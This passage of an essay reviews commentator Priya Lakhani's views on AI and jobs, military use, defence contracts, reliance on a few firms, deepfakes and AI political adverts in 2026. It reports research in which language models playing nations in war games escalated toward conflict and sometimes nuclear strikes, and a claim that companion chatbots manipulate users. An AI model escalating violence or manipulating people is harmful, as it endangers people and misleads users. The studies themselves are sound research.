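Her argument holds even if the article was right about creativity. A company needs an advert that sells its product, not the best one a person could make. If software can make that advert for almost nothing, the talent of the person it replaces hardly matters. In May 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, described roughly this plan, in which a business would tell Meta its goal and budget, and Meta would make the adverts. He was promoting his own product, so his forecast deserves the same caution as the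 agency's.

If AI makes adverts cheaper by letting one designer do the work of two, an agency can still keep all its designers as long as clients order twice as much. Early evidence from freelancers suggests demand didn't grow nearly that fast. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied job posts on a large freelancing site. After ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell by 21% compared with work that AI couldn't easily do. Posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% after image generators appeared.

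### Employment by 2026

Companies can easily stop using freelancers, and the effect on ordinary employment has been smaller. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total headcount.

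Statistics Canada found even less evidence that AI is driving the decline in youth hiring. Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests that the job market is weak for young workers in general. Some of the gap elsewhere may have the same cause.

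Lakhani was probably right about employers' motives, but so far employers seem to have saved money mainly by hiring fewer beginners rather than by dismissing staff, and there has been no mass unemployment.

### Retraining or a basic income

Lakhani had already discussed jobs on PBS's *Amanpour and Company* (2025), on a panel with Leahy, the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall and Nina Schick, who wrote a book on deepfakes. PBS dates the programme to 2 January 2025, but the conversation must come from the summer of 2023, because the panel treats the film *Oppenheimer* and that year's Hollywood strikes as current news. This makes it the earliest of three broadcasts that preserve Lakhani's words. The full transcript has no speaker names, but Lakhani mentions her work with Vallance and her seat on the AI Council, so most of her longer answers are easy to identify.

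The presenter, Christiane Amanpour, asked whether AI would lead to a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Schick thought it was time to consider the idea. Lakhani said governments could choose between spending heavily on such schemes and taking a long-term approach to lifelong learning, so that people could retrain as technology advanced. She clearly preferred the second, which would also bring CENTURY more business.

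Retraining can work only if AI leaves people jobs to move into, and Leahy and Hall disagreed about whether it will. Leahy argued that earlier machines each removed one bottleneck. Steam engines replaced muscle, which made planning and invention more valuable, and computers then took over calculation. But people can do only a finite number of things, he said, and if machines do all of them more cheaply, employers will choose the machines. Hall acknowledged his point but said that past technologies had created more jobs than they displaced, and she expected AI to bring a four-day week.

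If Hall is right, retraining moves people into the new jobs, but if Leahy is right, machines will soon take those jobs too. The studies from 2026 can't settle this, because AI doesn't yet do everything. They do point to a gap in Lakhani's plan, because a graduate who can't get a first job needs an employer willing to hire a beginner, which a course can't provide.

### How much AI might add to the economy

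Forecasts of AI's effect on global GDP came up often in these debates, and people tended to quote them loosely. On the PBS panel, Schick mentioned a McKinsey estimate of up to $4.4 trillion from 63 uses of AI. The full estimate was a range of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7% over ten years. The accountancy firm PwC forecast in 2017 that AI of every kind would raise global GDP in 2030 by up to 14%, or about $15.7 trillion. That forecast came five years before ChatGPT, so it can't be evidence about chatbots.

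All three firms advise or finance companies that adopt AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), expected productivity to rise by less than 1% over ten years. He assumed that AI could profitably do only about one task in twenty, a share that already looks too low. None of these estimates measures how much of the gain would go to workers, the issue Lakhani raised about advertising.

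### Military use

In February 2024 Lakhani also argued for using AI in intelligence analysis and military training. Both uses are easier to defend than an autonomous weapon. Intelligence agencies collect far more material than their analysts can read, and a trainee who makes a terrible decision in a simulation harms nobody.

But analysis can quickly lead to killing. Two months later, +972 Magazine reported in *'Lavender'* that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark suspected militants in Gaza, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described its systems as tools for analysts. Lavender wasn't a chatbot. However, a language model that summarises intelligence could create the same problem if the people reading its summaries have no time to check them.

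Lakhani compared the competition over military AI to the nuclear arms race. The comparison explains the motive well, since each country fears what a rival will do if it holds back. It is less useful as a guide to arms control. Inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but a defence ministry can switch a model from translating documents to choosing targets without building anything new. Counting chips, the approach she praised that month, would show how much computing power a country had but not what it was used for.

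### The war-game study

Lakhani cited *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a study of how language models behave when they run countries in a crisis. The researchers created eight fictional nations and had the same model play all of them. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a chatbot helpful and safe.

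Each game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. The nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from waiting or opening talks to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. One scenario began peacefully, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack. Rivera and colleagues scored each action, with negative points for de-escalation and the most points for nuclear strikes, and tracked the total over time.

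All five models escalated at least some of the time, often suddenly, and tended to build up arms against each other. Of the four models with safety training, GPT-3.5 escalated most, and its average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 even in the scenario that began peacefully. GPT-4-Base was the most erratic and once justified a nuclear attack by writing "We have it! Let's use it."

That line made the study famous, but it came from a model that OpenAI didn't offer to the public as a chatbot. Nuclear strikes were rare overall. The more important finding is that ordinary chatbots drifted towards conflict without a clear reason. But the study had no human players for comparison, and people also escalate in war games. Because the same model played all eight countries, a flaw in how it played one was likely to appear in the other seven.

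In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had language models simulate the same players. The experts and the models took broadly similar approaches, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their responses.

Newer models haven't removed the concern. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three of them against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. His scenarios began with nuclear powers in confrontation, so this figure isn't comparable with the rare strikes in the 2024 study. The result is still a strong reason not to let a model choose a country's next move, but a weaker objection to the analysis and training that Lakhani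 had in mind.

### OpenAI and defence contracts

Lakhani also discussed OpenAI's removal of a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, and why defence contracts appeal to such companies. OpenAI kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people, and said it was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity.

The change permitted the kinds of use she favoured, but it also replaced a simple rule with one that needs interpretation. The old wording barred a general's staff from using ChatGPT at all. The new wording leaves OpenAI, which also wants the contract, to decide whether summarising drone footage counts as helping to harm people.

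She was right about the appeal. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril to improve defences against drones. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic, Google and xAI won similar contracts the next month.

Governments also have power over the companies. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work. A company's restrictions are hard to maintain when a large customer can go to a competitor.

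### Depending on a few companies

Lakhani mentioned Britain's concern about putting sensitive data into models that outside firms run. A government that sends a secret document to such a model has to trust the company's security and its promises about what data it keeps. The government can avoid this by running the model on its own machines. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence gave Google Cloud a £400 million contract for a system disconnected from the public internet.

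That protects the data but leaves the ministry dependent on Google for updates, repairs and the next contract. Lakhani had raised a broader concern about dependence in 2023, when she told the PBS panel that the problem was power concentrated in "about four or five companies". She asked whether it was safe for other businesses to keep building applications on black-box models, which don't let outsiders see how they produce their answers.

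Her worry about applications is easy to justify, because a fault in one model can affect every product that uses it. Capable models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, have since given businesses more choice. A company can keep using an old version of such a model after the developer changes or withdraws it, though these models are often just as hard to understand.

Alegre made a stronger charge on *AI Decoded*, arguing that AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners, make people dependent on a business model. A government department can replace a supplier it dislikes, at some cost, but someone attached to a particular companion can't switch so easily, and the company knows that.

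Amanpour's panel discussed a woman in San Diego who had left her boyfriend within two months of downloading the companion app Replika. Leahy told the panel that AI companions are very good at manipulating people because they are endlessly patient and have no needs of their own. In February 2023 Replika's owner removed erotic conversation from the app, and many users reacted as if a partner had changed overnight. The company restored the feature for existing users the next month.

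In November 2025, the BBC examined an app from 2wai that makes digital clones of dead relatives. The dependence could be even harder to escape with this app. If the price goes up, a grieving customer must pay or lose the clone.

### Deepfakes

Lakhani said little about deepfakes in the two editions of *AI Decoded*, except that nearly every segment had covered them. The April 2024 item on fake news fits that description, though ERA (2024), a broadcast library for schools and universities, lists it without naming the speakers. She said much more in the 2023 conversation. According to a second transcript of PBS's *Amanpour and Company*, which names the speakers, she asked whether her children, then 11 and 13, would grow up in a world where they could trust information.

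She was also worried about banks that identify customers by voice. In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox had already got into his own Lloyds account with an AI copy of his voice. Lakhani suggested a second security check, which is sensible because a criminal who had cloned a customer's voice would then also need something like the customer's phone.

Lakhani and Schick disagreed about trying to detect AI-made content. Schick called looking for all of it a fool's errand, because most online content would soon contain some AI work. She wanted honest producers to prove where their content came from. Lakhani thought detection was still worth attempting, partly to protect artists and news organisations whose work AI companies were using. But a musician would need to know whose songs a model was trained on, and a detector can at best show that AI made a song.

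*AI Decoded* returned to these methods in autumn 2024, in discussions without Lakhani. The speakers were Hare, Alegre, Miles Taylor (a former chief of staff at the US Department of Homeland Security) and Christian Schroeder de Witt (an AI security researcher at Oxford). They covered watermarks, provenance, detection and the use of fakes to keep people from voting.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI tool adds to its output. It helps only if the tool's maker includes one, and editing can damage it. To record a file's provenance, or origin, a camera or newsroom computes a short code from the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check it against the signature, which won't match if somebody has altered the file. But a screenshot loses the signature, and most genuine videos never had one, so a missing signature doesn't prove that a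 video is fake.

When fakes are rare, even an accurate deepfake detector can flag more genuine videos than fake ones. If 100 of 10,000 videos are fake, a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos will flag 95 fakes and 495 genuine videos. Only about 16% of its warnings will be correct. A newsroom can investigate each warning, but a platform that automatically deleted every flagged video would mostly remove genuine ones.

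The fear about voting had a clear precedent. In January 2024 thousands of people in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a fake Joe Biden voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Signed video would not have helped them, because the fake was audio only. The US communications regulator fined the consultant behind the call $6 million.

### The 2026 midterms

AI became common in American political advertising in 2026. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (November 2026) put spending at over 3,000 times the 2024 level. The ratio is so large mainly because the implied 2024 total was less than about $63,000. Republican-affiliated groups paid for about 90% of the ads. Amanpour's panel watched an earlier example, a 2023 advert in which the Republican Party used AI to depict imagined disasters after a Biden victory.

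The spending total doesn't measure deception, because some campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage. Others went further, including one whose advert showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue the candidate never gave. Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (October 2026) that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which didn't disclose it. Labels that depend on a campaign's honesty aren't enough. These figures don't show whether the adverts changed any votes.

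Voters also got wrong information without anyone trying to deceive them. In an October test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 14% of chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). A wrong deadline can stop someone from voting, whether it comes from a fake politician or a chatbot's mistake. Lakhani's 2023 proposal to teach source-checking in every curriculum would help, but only if people think to check an answer that sounds official.

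Even a fake that everyone can identify may be hard to remove. In *I'm watching myself on YouTube saying things I would never say* (2026), Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, describes hundreds of videos that copied his face and voice. He asked Google, Meta and others to take them down. Some disappeared after a week or more, then came back at once under other names, and within days he had given up. The BBC made an edition of *AI Decoded* about his case that January. He has long accused these companies of having too much power, but his complaint about the videos doesn't depend on that view. A better detector wouldn't have solved his problem, because he was already telling the platforms which videos were fake. He needed them to act faster and to block new copies.
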